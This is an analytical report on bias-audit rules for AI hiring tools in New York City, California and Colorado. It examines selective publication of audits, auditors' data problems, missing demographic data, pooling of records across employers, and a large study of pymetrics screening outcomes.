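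Colorado's treatment of evidence may matter more than its definition. Both versions in the August notice presume that a score influenced a decision if it concerned the applicant, the decision-maker either reviewed it or saw information filtered by it, and the decision agreed with it. The employer can rebut this presumption, for instance by showing that someone with the necessary knowledge and authority independently reviewed substantial other information. Crenshaw objects to the agreement condition because a good reviewer and a good tool will often agree. That is a fair point about what agreement proves, but only the employer has records of what its reviewer did.

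A New York employer that considers itself exempt does not have to submit evidence to anyone, at least until DCWP investigates. In Colorado, an employer in the same position would have a reason to keep evidence in case the attorney general asked for it. Job seekers would still face null compliance, because they could not see those records.

### A recruiter with a general chatbot

Suppose a recruiter pastes 50 résumés into a general-purpose chatbot and asks which five applicants to interview. The employer has not bought a hiring tool, but the chatbot's answer is a recommendation from a machine-learning system. All three laws could apply, depending on what the recruiter does next. The table shows how each law would most likely apply, based on its wording.

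| What the recruiter does | New York City | California privacy rules | Colorado draft rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews the five and leaves the other résumés unread | Covered | Covered, if the employer is large enough | Covered, unless the chatbot exclusion applies |
| Reads all 50 and gives the chatbot's answer less weight | Not covered, if the answer overrules nothing | Not covered, if the recruiter is qualified and has authority | Presumed covered where the decision matches the answer, but the employer can rebut this |
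| Asks only for neutral summaries and decides from those | Probably not covered, for lack of a score or recommendation | Depends on whether the recruiter also considers other relevant information | Probably not covered |

Summaries are a weak point in New York's definition. If the chatbot leaves out an applicant's best qualification, that applicant may lose an interview even though the chatbot never scored or ranked anyone. Colorado excludes tools that a person uses only to summarise or organise information for human review. But its draft rules treat any "opinion, characterization, or non-objective conclusion" as an inference, so a tool whose summary called someone a weak communicator might not qualify for the exclusion.

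Colorado also excludes chatbots that answer consumers' questions or make recommendations to them, on two conditions (Davis Polk, *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*). The chatbot must not have been marketed, configured or intended for use in consequential decisions such as hiring, and its acceptable use policy must prohibit using its output for them. A policy that allowed such use with human supervision would not meet the second condition.

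Under the act, the chatbot must not be "intended by a person" for such decisions, but the act doesn't specify which person. If "person" means only the company that offers the chatbot, a recruiter who broke the company's policy would still benefit from the exclusion, and applicants would lose the act's protection because of a ban that the recruiter ignored. If it includes the recruiter, asking for a shortlist defeats the exclusion. The second reading seems better, because the act uses "developer" or "deployer" elsewhere when it means one or the other. It is also unclear whether a recruiter at work is one of the "consumers" the exclusion refers to, though the act's definition of a consumer includes employees.

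Even if the act covers the employer, it may not require the model's developer to help. Developers must supply documentation only for uses they marketed, configured, sold or licensed the technology for. If hiring is not one of those uses, the employer might have to explain the chatbot's role to a rejected applicant without any documentation from the developer.

The employer may not know that its recruiters are using a hiring tool. Licensed screening software leaves a contract and an invoice, but a recruiter who uses a personal chatbot account may leave no record in the employer's systems. The employer could then honestly but mistakenly say, in a survey like the one by Wright and colleagues, that the law did not apply to it.

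## Are unfavourable audits kept from the public?

Auditors say some New York employers have paid for a bias audit and then not posted it. It is harder to show that they did so because the results were bad. Wright and colleagues suspect this, partly because the audits their students found in late 2023 looked much better than auditors' descriptions of the tools on the market, but much of that difference comes from comparing single ratios with whole tools. The auditors' accounts of unposted audits are better evidence, and employers have a reason to withhold a bad result.

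### Nine low ratios out of 386

The 13 different reports that the students found gave 386 impact ratios between them. Nine of these, or 2.3%, were below the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. (Wright and colleagues put the share above the threshold at 96%, but their own count gives 97.7%.)

People from the audit industry described a worse market in interviews for the companion study, *Auditing Work*. They said that many hiring tools, and perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Only *Null Compliance* reports this remark, and it does not give the number of interviewees who made it. The interviewees had seen audits that outsiders had not, so their impression is worth taking seriously, but nobody else can check it.

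Wright and colleagues consider several explanations for the high published ratios. Employers may post good audits and withhold bad ones, or the auditors may have measured the tools wrongly. Another possibility is that almost none of these employers used a tool with low ratios, though the researchers think this unlikely. They call their evidence "fully consistent" with selective publication but say it cannot prove that this happened. Consumer Reports, which took part in the study, draws the same inference in its *New Research* summary without that caution.

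Employers may also fix their tools before they publish anything. An article in the National Law Review advises companies to put lawyers in charge of every significant audit, so that legal privilege keeps the analysis confidential, and then to agree on corrections and prepare any public summary as a separate project. The posted table may not show whether high ratios come from a corrected tool, which would be a success for the law, or from a search for more flattering records, which would be another form of selection.

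### How half of all audits can contain a low ratio

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examined 116 audits posted by November 2024 and found that 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. That figure is a share of audits, while the Cornell study's 2.3% is a share of ratios, so they can both be true. An audit with one ratio below 0.8 out of 30 counts towards the 53%, although only about 3% of its ratios are low.

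The 386 ratios came from 13 reports, or about 30 per report. If each ratio independently has a 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, the chance that all 30 are at or above 0.8 is 0.977^30, or about 49%. The chance that at least one is below 0.8 is therefore about 51%, very close to 53%.

The match is less exact than it looks, because Gerchick and colleagues count each combination of tool and job as a separate audit. Their 116 audits came from 44 reports, an average of 2.6 per report. If the Cornell reports also averaged 2.6 audits, each audit would have had only about 11 ratios. A full set of tables has 23, covering two sexes, seven racial or ethnic categories and the 14 combinations. The result depends heavily on which number of ratios per audit is right.

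| Ratios in an audit | Chance of at least one low ratio if 2.3% are low | Share of low ratios needed for 53% of audits to have one |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 23% | 6.6% |
| 23 | 42% | 3.2% |
| 30 | 51% | 2.5% |

Ratios in the same audit aren't independent either, because they share a comparison group and the same applicants appear in the tables for sex, race and the two combined. Low ratios therefore tend to occur in the same audits, and more audits have none than if the ratios were independent. The later collection probably had a somewhat higher share of low ratios than the Cornell reports, but the two findings are compatible.

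If a tool violates the four-fifths rule whenever any one group's ratio falls below 0.8, then most published audits show a violation. The auditors said roughly the same of tools on the market, so there may be no gap between the published audits and the market for selective publication to explain. The auditors may have meant something worse, such as low ratios for large groups of applicants, but Wright and colleagues don't specify.

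Employers don't publish only clean audits, since 53% of the published audits report a low ratio. They may still be more likely to publish clean ones. If they were twice as likely to publish a clean audit as one with a low ratio, about 69% of all audits would have a low ratio.

Some employers posted low ratios from the start. Fleischer-Black (2023) compared five audits in *NYC AI Audit Law*, a trade publication article written two months after enforcement began.

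| Employer | Applications in the audit | Lowest ratios reported |
|---|---|---|
| NBC Universal | 4.1 million, pooled from several employers | 0.82 |
| Morgan Stanley | 263,064 | 0.903 |
| Bloomberg | 7,930 | 0.83 |
| The Hartford | 140 and 136, for two jobs | 0.65 in groups of 15 or more; 0.33 in groups under ten |
| Frito-Lay | Not reported | 0.62 and 0.65 |

The Hartford and Frito-Lay reports together contained at least seven low ratios, nearly as many as the students found in 13 reports. The Hartford's audit warned that ratios from such small samples "may be volatile or meaningless". An employer can publish a low ratio more comfortably with that excuse, so withholding would probably be most common where a low ratio is based on thousands of applicants. The three large audits above fit that pattern, since none has a ratio below 0.8. But large samples also produce fewer low ratios by chance,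 and five audits are too few to separate the two effects.

### Audits that employers paid for and did not post

The most direct evidence that companies withhold audits comes from the auditors. Wright and colleagues report that several audit firms had clients who paid for an audit of a system covered by the law and then declined to post the audit. They do not report what those audits found. Clients might withhold favourable audits too, and some had reasons for withholding that did not depend on the results.

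One reason was that some companies decided the law didn't cover them. Paul White of Resolution Economics, an audit firm, told Fleischer-Black that several clients put their audits aside after the city issued its final rules in April 2023. They had concluded that people were involved enough in their hiring decisions for the law not to apply. An auditor could describe such a system as covered while the client sincerely believed it wasn't. A lawyer at another firm suggested that some companies took "publish" to mean giving the summary only to candidates. That reading conflicts with the city's rules, but companies that adopted it would keep their audits offline whether the results were good or bad.

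At least one employer posted an unfavourable audit and then removed it before the students began searching on 24 October 2023. The audit, which the ACLU's researchers had archived, gave ratios below 0.8 for two demographic groups. The employer did not answer when Wright and colleagues asked about it. They suggest the employer may have stopped using such tools in New York.

That would explain the removal but would not make it lawful. A summary must stay online for six months after the tool's last use, so an employer that used the tool for a covered job on or after 5 July should have kept its summary up until at least January 2024. The removal was lawful only if the employer had stopped using the tool by the spring, or if the law had never applied. Either is possible, and one case could not establish a pattern anyway.

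Other reports have disappeared without any sign that the results were the cause. Gerchick and colleagues dropped one report from their data because its publisher removed it before they could check their figures. They also saw employers and auditors replace old audits with new ones at the same web address, which left the earlier results available only to people who had saved a copy.

Auditors could largely settle the question, because they know both the results and which clients posted them. Suppose audit firms completed 50 audits with a low ratio and 50 without. If clients posted 10 of the low ones and 30 of the others, that would be strong evidence of selective posting, while 20 of each would count against it. The firms could publish these totals without naming any client, although the explanations about scope would still need checking.

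### The fine against the lawsuit

An employer that keeps using a tool after a bad audit must either publish the audit, which gives possible plaintiffs a reason to sue, or keep it private, which breaks the hiring law. The law requires auditors to calculate the same ratios that a disparate-impact case would use. One interviewee in *Auditing Work* said that a published audit could become the basis of a lawsuit or regulatory action. Another recalled clients treating a bad result as "the worst thing in the world that could happen to us".

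Wright and colleagues argue that a federal or private discrimination case can cost much more than the fines for one violation a day, which total at most about $547,500 a year. Their example doesn't support this. iTutorGroup, a tutoring company, settled with the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) for $365,000, which is less than that yearly maximum. The case also concerned alleged age discrimination, which New York's bias audit does not measure. The EEOC said the company's software rejected women over 55 and men over 60.

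The argument is stronger when it weighs each cost by its likelihood. With only two complaints in two years and no publicly reported penalty, a fine has looked unlikely. If an employer puts its chance of paying the maximum fine at 1%, the expected cost of staying silent is $5,475. If publishing a low ratio raises the chance of a $365,000 settlement by two percentage points, the expected cost of publishing is $7,300, before any legal fees. The percentages are invented, but they show that silence can be cheaper even if a lawsuit would cost less than the maximum fine.

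A discriminatory tool is still unlawful if its audit is kept private. Rejected applicants can sue, and they may obtain the audit during the case unless legal privilege protects it. But they first have to suspect that the tool treated them unfairly, and a published ratio of 0.6 would give them reason to. The EEOC would also usually need to be pursuing a complaint before it saw unpublished figures.

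Skipping the audit may look even safer, because a plaintiff cannot find a bad result if the employer never measured its ratios. Wright and colleagues call this deliberate ignorance. Skipping the audit also saves the auditor's fee and carries the same small risk of a fine as hiding a completed one.

Publishing an audit has become safer relative to withholding it since they wrote in 2024. Mills reports a federal memo against disparate-impact enforcement, which makes a case by the federal government less likely, though private plaintiffs can still sue. WilmerHale describes DCWP as willing to seek substantial sums and to hold individuals liable, but this will matter little for hiring tools until DCWP brings a case about one.

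### Why silence does not give an employer away

Economic theory gives a reason to expect firms to publish bad audits even without enforcement. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that, under certain conditions, people should treat a firm's silence as bad news, which pushes nearly every firm to disclose.

Suppose five employers have audits whose lowest ratios are 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Candidates prefer higher ratios and know that every employer has an audit, but see only the published ones. If nobody publishes, candidates assume each employer has the average ratio, 0.8, so the employers with 1.0 and 0.9 gain by publishing. The other three now average 0.7, so the employer with 0.8 publishes as well. The remaining two average 0.65, so the employer with 0.7 also publishes. Only the employer with 0.6 stays silent, and candidates can infer that its ratio is the lowest.

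This happens only if publishing costs little, the figures can be verified, and candidates know that a silent employer has something to publish. In 1985 the accounting scholar Ronald Dye showed that without the last condition, firms with bad news can hide among firms that are silent because they have no information.

Suppose five more employers have no audit because they use no hiring tool, and candidates would rate them at 0.8 if they knew this. The employers with 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8 still publish. The silent group is these five plus the employers with 0.7 and 0.6, and its average is about 0.76. The employers with 0.7 and 0.6 would lose by publishing, so they stay silent. If 95 employers had no audit instead of five, the silent group's average would be almost 0.80. The audited employer with 0.8 would gain so little from publishing that a slight risk of a lawsuit could deter it.

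Publication is compulsory in New York, but employers decide for themselves whether the law applies and the city rarely checks, so it works much like a voluntary system. Employers that withhold an audit are also hard to tell apart from those with nothing to publish, since many have no covered tool and some have stopped using theirs. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers dropped AI tools to avoid the audits. Employment lawyers and AI experts warned in the article that this could make screening more biased.

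Of the 267 employers in the Cornell study advertising jobs in the city, 253 had no audit that the students could find. If ten of them were withholding an unfavourable one, a candidate who assumed that all 253 were doing so would be wrong about 243. Avoiding them all would mean giving up most of the job market. Few candidates are likely to do that, so an employer loses very little by not publishing an audit.

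The theory suggests removing the innocent explanations for not publishing an audit. The city could make every large employer declare whether it uses a hiring tool and, if it considers the tool exempt, explain why. An employer with a bad audit would then have to publish it, admit to a violation or lie to a regulator. The city could also have auditors report each audit they complete, so that DCWP could ask about any that never appeared online. An interviewee in *Auditing Work* suggested requiring vendors to publish the audits of all the employers using their tools.

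### A safe harbour for employers that publish

A safe harbour protects people from some legal liability if they meet certain conditions. Here it would limit how far others could use a published audit against the employer. Wright and colleagues note that no federal body has offered a safe harbour for audits done under a city or state law. They argue that without one, the law can make withholding a bad result less risky than reducing the bias.

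The idea of safe harbours is older than the New York law. At a congressional hearing in 2018, Representative Darrell Issa said they should exist to promote the use of AI, and all the witnesses agreed, according to the HR Policy Association, an employers' group. The group linked safe harbours to hiring, where it expected lawsuits over disparate impact.

The case for not holding published audits against employers is that plaintiffs lose little. They can't use an audit that an employer hides or never commissions, so the protection gives up evidence that mostly would not have existed. In return, the public learns which tools have low ratios, other customers of the same vendor are warned, and employers have less reason to avoid measuring.

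The objection is that a safe harbour could shield discrimination. An applicant rejected by a biased tool might lose a claim because the employer had posted a table showing the bias. Since New York's law doesn't require a fix, a company could post a ratio of 0.5 every year, keep using the tool and remain immune. Auditors also have much freedom in choosing data, so an employer might gain protection from an audit that measured very little.

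This is a decisive objection to permanent immunity, but weaker protection would avoid most of it. Bussing, in *Compensation & Pay Equity Law Review*, proposes regular audits of all employment decisions, whether or not the employer uses AI. Under this proposal, employers would have a safe-harbour period to fix problems before the authorities enforced discrimination law as usual. An employer that found a ratio of 0.6 might have six months to change or drop the tool. Applicants rejected during those months would still lose out unless the rule preserved their claims to compensation.

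Another design would bar plaintiffs from using the published summary as evidence, but still let them sue over the same hiring decisions and prove the disparity from the employer's own records. This would leave victims with a remedy, but it would give employers less reason to publish, because many of them fear that the summary will prompt someone to look at those records.

New York City could offer such protection only under its own laws. A safe harbour from applicants' federal claims would need an act of Congress. Even that would not affect employers that wrongly consider themselves exempt and never commission an audit.

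## What data do auditors get, and what do the published figures show?

A New York bias audit needs only each applicant's sex and race, and the score or decision the tool gave them. An auditor who has this data can calculate every required ratio in an afternoon. Auditors have struggled more to get the data, because the employer must have the audit done but the vendor often holds the records.

### Getting records from the vendor

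One auditor interviewed for *Auditing Work* said vendors' cooperation was "key" and getting it was one of the biggest obstacles to complying with the law. This auditor saw the vendor as the only adversary and had to be "kind of aggressive" to get the data. Two other auditors said non-disclosure agreements between their clients and the vendors had kept them from getting data they needed. Vendors worried about exposing proprietary systems or sensitive records, so auditors often worked through a database or programming interface that gave them only limited access to the data. Negotiating access made audits take longer.

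The employer's legal duty doesn't help its auditor get data from the vendor. The employer has separate contracts with the vendor and the auditor, but the vendor and auditor have no contract with each other. The law binds only the employer, so it creates no duty between them. The auditor can therefore demand from the vendor only what the employer's licence entitles the employer to. If the employer has promised confidentiality, it may not be free to share even the records it has.

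An employer could avoid this by insisting, before it signs the licence, that the vendor agree to supply audit data every year. That is realistic for a large bank choosing between vendors, but much less so for a small firm halfway through a standard contract. Vendors have a commercial reason to cooperate, since customers in New York can't lawfully use a covered tool without an audit. Some vendors commission the audit themselves and share it with their customers. The employer then doesn't have to press the vendor for data, but has little say over which records the auditor sees.

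Clients could be difficult too. One auditor described clients as "frugal" with their data until the first results showed a problem, when they gave full access. Another said that clients first responded to a bad result by suggesting they must have sent the wrong data. They may sometimes have been right, but a client that rechecks its records only after a bad result will correct the mistakes that made the tool look worse and leave the ones that made it look better.

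### Choosing which records to count

An employer also has a lot of freedom over which records go into the audit. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the city's answers to common questions, allows an employer to limit the data to one region or period, though the audit should explain why. The auditor who had been aggressive with vendors told the researchers that someone acting in bad faith "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". This auditor would not do that, but the guidance on sampling does not prevent it.

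A client can select favorable data without deleting any applicants' records, by choosing which period to audit. A year of records contains ten runs of consecutive quarters, from a single quarter to the full year, and each gives a different ratio. The client could calculate all ten and publish the best. The summary would have to describe the period used but not disclose the other nine results.

Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, report that the mix of groups in some published audits made them suspect that the data did not come from New York. They work for Eticas.ai, which sells software for these audits. They recommend using only data from the past 12 months of hiring relevant to the city. This would make audits easier to compare but leave smaller employers with fewer records. Employers with too few may switch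 to test data, which has worse problems.

The yearly audit requirement doesn't guarantee new data. Gerchick and colleagues compared 13 reports from 2023 with their 2024 successors. Some of the later reports appeared to cover the same period as the earlier ones, while others used newer records, sometimes mixed with old ones. Nearly all kept the same auditor and type of data.

An auditor who receives a finished file usually can't tell whether rows are missing from it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino suggest that regulators fully re-examine a small percentage of audited systems, working with each system's developers and auditors to run it and see whether the submitted data match. Even a low chance of such a check would make sending a doctored file riskier.

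### Applicants whose race or sex is unknown

An otherwise complete file may still lack applicants' race and sex, which the audit is about, because applicants can decline to give them and some employers never ask. One auditor had clients who did not collect this information "because it's sensitive" and then claimed that their tools could not be biased without it.

Other clients guessed their applicants' demographics. The city bans inferred demographics in these audits, but auditors told the researchers that the practice continues, often based on applicants' names. One client with no data on gender assumed an even split because the national population is about half male and half female. If that client also divided the successful applicants evenly, its impact ratio would be 1.0 regardless of the tool's actual results.

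More careful guesses also tend to understate disparities. Suppose a tool selects 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.67. If a name-based method mislabels a random fifth of each sex, the group labelled as women contains 80 women and 20 men, of whom 44 were selected. The group labelled as men has 56 selected, so the ratio rises to 0.79.

The audits that Gerchick and colleagues analysed show how common missing data is. The six researchers spent hundreds of hours compiling 116 audits from 44 reports. The audits came from 31 organisations and covered tools from 22 vendors. Eleven auditors carried them out, and three of these, Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI, produced more than half of the reports. The researchers extracted the tables with software or by hand, checked every entry against the original, and recorded the figures as published, even when a selection rate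 didn't match the counts beside it.

In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Several audits had more applicants with missing information than without. New York's ratios leave out these unknown applicants, so Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far they could move each group's selection rate:

selected ÷ (applicants + unknown) ≤ true rate ≤ (selected + unknown) ÷ (applicants + unknown)

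The lower limit is the group's selection rate if every unknown applicant belonged to the group and was rejected, and the upper limit is the rate if they all belonged to it and were selected. Suppose a tool selected 50 of a group's 100 known applicants, and another 40 applicants are unknown. The published rate is 0.50, but the true rate could be anywhere from 0.36 (50 ÷ 140) to 0.64 (90 ÷ 140). If the highest group's rate is 0.60, the published impact ratio is 0.83, but the true ratio could be as low as 0.60.

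Under these limits, 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. This is not an estimate of how many are, because the unknown applicants can't all belong to every group at once, and the tool probably didn't reject all of them. The 70% also includes ratios that were already below 0.8 as published, and ratios for groups, such as Native Hawaiians, that are so small that a few unknown applicants could produce almost any value.

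The share falls to 28% under the milder assumption that unknown applicants have the same mix of race and sex as known ones. But the lower limit of this narrower range still assumes that the tool rejected every unknown applicant assigned to the group. Gerchick and colleagues preferred the wider range because the research they reviewed suggested that people who don't report their race or sex are unlikely to resemble those who do.

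Employers could narrow the range without learning anyone's race by disclosing how many of the applicants whose race is unknown had advanced, since the tool has already scored or sorted them. If 30 of the 40 had advanced, the group could gain at most 30 advanced applicants and ten rejected ones. Its rate would then be between 50 ÷ 110 and 80 ÷ 130.

| Assumption about the 40 unknown applicants | Group's selection rate | Impact ratio, if the highest rate is 0.60 |
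|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in a New York audit | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| All 40 could belong to the group | 0.36 to 0.64 | 0.60 to 1.07 |
| 20 belong to the group | 0.42 to 0.58 | 0.69 to 0.97 |
| Any number belong, but 30 of the 40 advanced | 0.45 to 0.62 | 0.76 to 1.03 |

Gerchick and colleagues recommend requiring auditors to publish the rate for unknown applicants. This seems to be the easiest improvement available, since auditors need the underlying records anyway.

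Auditors may omit groups below 2% from the ratios. This can exclude more people from the combined tables than from the tables for race, because the combined tables split each racial group by sex. According to census figures cited by Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, women of two or more races make up 1.8% of the city's population and men of two or more races make up 1.6%. If an applicant pool mirrored the city, people of two or more races would have a ratio in the table for race, but an auditor could omit both the men and the women from the combined table.

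### Test data from a random-number generator

In the collection, 75% of the reports used historical data and about 16% used test data, the fallback for employers without enough historical records. The researchers couldn't tell which kind the remaining 9% used.

At least one audit generated its applicants' scores with random.uniform, a Python function that picks numbers from a range with equal probability, so the scores had nothing to do with the tool. About half of each group will score above the median under this method. With 1,000 invented applicants in each of two groups, the ratio of the two groups' rates would almost never fall below 0.8, however biased the tool was. In another audit, the test data gave every group an identical selection rate.

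With test data, an auditor could give the tool pairs of résumés that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the scores, which would isolate the effect of the name as historical data can't. But the city chose not to set requirements for test data, to allow "flexibility and development of best practices", so an auditor can fill in the required table using either paired résumés or random numbers.

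The city's guidance also points to test data for employers that don't collect demographic data and lack enough historical records for a statistically significant audit. An employer can therefore avoid examining how its tool treated real applicants by never asking for their race. A candidate who sees good ratios could easily overlook the summary's explanation of the test data.

### One table for several employers

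When a vendor pools records from employers that use the same tool, the auditor has more applicants to count, but the pooled data can hide a disparity at one employer.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer X | 50 of 100 (50%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 0.6 |
| Employer Y | 200 of 400 (50%) | 220 of 400 (55%) | 1.1 |
| Pooled | 250 of 500 (50%) | 250 of 500 (50%) | 1.0 |

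Employer X can post the pooled ratio of 1.0 because it contributed its own records. Its own ratio is 0.6, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. Employer Y slightly favours women, which cancels out the disparity at X. Pooling would still hide X's result if Y selected exactly half of each sex, because the pooled ratio would be 0.92.

Pooling can also create a disparity that doesn't exist at any employer. Suppose 400 men and 100 women apply to one employer, which selects 80% of each group, while 100 men and 400 women apply to another, which selects 20% of each. Each employer has a ratio of 1.0. Together they select 340 of 500 men and 160 of 500 women, for a ratio of 0.47, because most of the women applied to the employer with the lower selection rate. A pooled ratio, whether high or low, therefore can't establish whether a particular employer has a disparity.

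Employers that pool their data for an audit don't have to be hiring for the same kind of job. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit.

The researchers also found identical results in reports from different employers. They call these silent duplicates because the reports don't mention the repetition. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue seemed to include results from the same calculations. DCI did all the audits with duplicates. The researchers could not determine the cause, which might have been pooling, a shared audit or, in some cases, coincidence.

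Pooling is lawful, so these duplicates are not evidence of wrongdoing, but they mean the 116 audits contain fewer than 116 independent results. If four employers post the same low ratio, it counts four times towards the 53% of audits with a low ratio.

### The Stanford study of 4.2 million applications

The largest test of what averages can hide comes from outside the New York audits. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied 4,197,168 applications from about 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. One vendor, pymetrics, screened all the applications between December 2018 and December 2022.

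Applicants to these employers play 12 or 16 short online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in a role from random people in the pymetrics database. The model gives each applicant a score from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted scores above 0.5 as recommendations. On average, the models did not recommend 41.8% of applications. The researchers treat the lack of a recommendation as a likely rejection, since few employers could review by hand the 2,404 applications that an average position received.

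Researchers from pymetrics had earlier combined all the positions and found no differences large enough to prompt scrutiny. The Stanford team's combined figures are consistent with that finding. The models recommended 52.5% of applications from Black applicants and 58.3% from white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. The study's own aggregate ratio for Black applicants, which averages across positions, is 0.84.

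The team then separately tested each position where at least 30 applicants had reported their race. It counted a position as having adverse impact, another term for disparate impact, if a group's ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. It used a correction to limit false alarms from running hundreds of tests.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 |
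| Positions with adverse impact | 82 (10.6%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.7% | 18.5% |
| Extra recommendations if the group had matched the highest rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

Without the correction, the counts would be 136 and 75 positions. Only six positions had adverse impact against Hispanic applicants after the correction, and four against white applicants. Disparities by sex alone were also rare.

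In computer and mathematical jobs, eight of the 48 positions tested had adverse impact against Black applicants, compared with two of 64 in sales. Yet the average ratio for the computer jobs was 0.81, still above 0.8. Averaging by occupation hid the disparities in every field except architecture and engineering, where the study could test only eight positions for Black applicants and ten for Asian applicants. More than half of the positions tested for Black applicants had no occupation code, so the comparison between fields is incomplete.

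Bana told Dunham (2026), in an interview for *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, that the result could be explained by a model that over-selects a group for warehouse jobs and under-selects it for finance jobs, so that the averages look balanced. The published figures suggest that dilution, in which a modest gap across most positions can hide a large one at a tenth of them, mattered at least as much as cancelling out. Black applicants already had a lower overall rate than white applicants, and very few positions had adverse impact against white applicants. Dunham's article also reports that 26% of Black applicants applied to the affected positions, but that figure is the share of applications, and the share of applicants is nearly 31%.

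The study doesn't fully support Dunham's headline. Its data end about six months before New York began enforcing its law, and the researchers did not examine any published New York audit. The tools "passed" the vendor's combined analysis. The study covers one vendor's games, and résumé screeners may behave differently. The study also can't establish whether the models picked good employees or whether any disparity was unlawful. According to Stanford University's summary (2026), the researchers don't yet know why the tools are biased.

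This study is also missing data. About 60% of applicants had no recorded race, partly because employers decide whether pymetrics may ask. The researchers expect that they undercounted the problem, because they had to exclude positions with too few applicants of known race and could not count affected people whose race was unknown. That is plausible for the totals, but as in the New York audits, the applicants of unknown race could raise or lower the ratio at any one position.

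The researchers want auditors to measure each position separately, which they note may conflict with New York's guidance. The guidance's worked example appears to pool all the records a vendor has collected from several employers. The guidance also doesn't define what counts as the same tool when a vendor trains separate models for its clients. The data covered 555 pymetrics models, 42 of which served positions at more than one company. Pooling records from a shared model is easier to defend than pooling them from all 555, because separately trained models can treat the same applicant differently.

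Measuring by position can leave too few applicants in each position to test. Even with 4.2 million applications, the team could test fewer than half of the 1,746 positions for adverse impact against Black applicants. At a small employer, most of the ratios for individual positions would be based on a handful of people. A reasonable compromise would be to require the combined table, along with separate results for any position with enough applicants.

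### Rejection by every employer

Some of the harm the Stanford team found would not appear in a bias audit, however good the data. About 10% of people who applied to four positions got no recommendation from any of them. If each model had independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, the share would be about 3%. The team made its own comparison using the actual rejection rates of the positions people applied to, and also found more of these complete rejections than independent decisions would produce.

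An applicant's game results stay on file for 330 days, so models that weight those results similarly will tend to reject the same people. For comparison, the team analysed an earlier experiment in which researchers sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. The number of complete rejections in that experiment was close to what independent decisions would produce. The two datasets differ in many ways, including the kinds of jobs and how often applicants succeeded, so the comparison supports the shared vendor as the explanation but does not prove it.

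The team also had pymetrics run 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 models. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But when the team simulated people applying more widely to jobs like those they had already sought, applicants needed 25 applications to bring their chance of being rejected every time below 0.1%. They would have needed ten if the decisions had been independent.

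An impact ratio compares groups, so it can be 1.0 even if the same people are rejected everywhere they apply. An employer's auditor could not detect this from the employer's records, which don't show where else its applicants applied. The vendor could detect it, because it gives each applicant a single ID across all its clients.

Bommasani and colleagues could see these records because pymetrics chose to share them. Under their agreement, the company had 30 days to review a paper before publication and could remove confidential information, but it could not veto the findings. Some New York auditors got less data from vendors than these researchers did, even though the employers who hired the auditors were legally required to have an audit. The researchers worry that their results will discourage other vendors from sharing data, and they suggest that legislators consider requiring access for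 researchers.

### Median scores and stricter cut-offs

New York's scoring rate counts everyone who scores above the median. Employers rarely want half of their applicants, so the rate can miss a much larger disparity among the top scorers.

*Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023) shows why with a simple case. Two groups have the same average score of 50, but one group's scores are more spread out, with a standard deviation of 14 rather than 6. The table gives the shares that pass at three cut-offs, assuming the groups are the same size and the scores follow bell curves.

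| Cut-off | Clustered group passes | Spread-out group passes | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | 88% | 69% | 0.79 |
| 50, the median | 50% | 50% | 1.0 |
| 64 | 1% | 16% | 0.06 |

A New York audit would report a ratio of 1.0 for both groups. An employer that interviewed only applicants scoring above 64 would take 16 from the spread-out group for every one from the clustered group. A cut-off of 43 would instead put the spread-out group at a disadvantage.

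The effect is smaller in the real data that Filippi and colleagues analysed. A recruitment company had scored candidates with ten different models and advanced those above 50 out of 100. The researchers had the sex and ethnicity of 77,460 candidates, and compared ratios at the median with those at the company's cut-off. For 16 of the 20 combinations of model and characteristic, both methods gave the same result on whether any group's ratio was below 0.8. The other four, all concerning ethnicity, are shown below.

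| Model and group | Ratio at the median | Ratio at the company's cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1, Black candidates | 0.800 | 0.786 |
| Model 3, two or more ethnicities | 0.852 | 0.746 |
| Model 5, two or more ethnicities | 0.879 | 0.775 |
| Model 2, Asian candidates | 0.799 | 0.912 |

Using the median concealed a low ratio in three cases and wrongly indicated one in the fourth. The difference between the two methods is too small to matter much for Model 1, but it is about 0.1 for two of the others. This company's cut-off was in the middle of its scale, and the researchers had expected the two methods to give similar results. An employer that interviewed only the top tenth of candidates would have a cut-off much further from the median.

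The median is still better than the city's earlier proposal, which compared groups' average scores. For Black candidates under Model 3, the averages give a comfortable 0.84, while the median gives 0.72, close to the 0.70 at the actual cut-off. The switch to the median made the audits more informative, though one auditor interviewed for *Auditing Work* complained that it caused delays and extra work.

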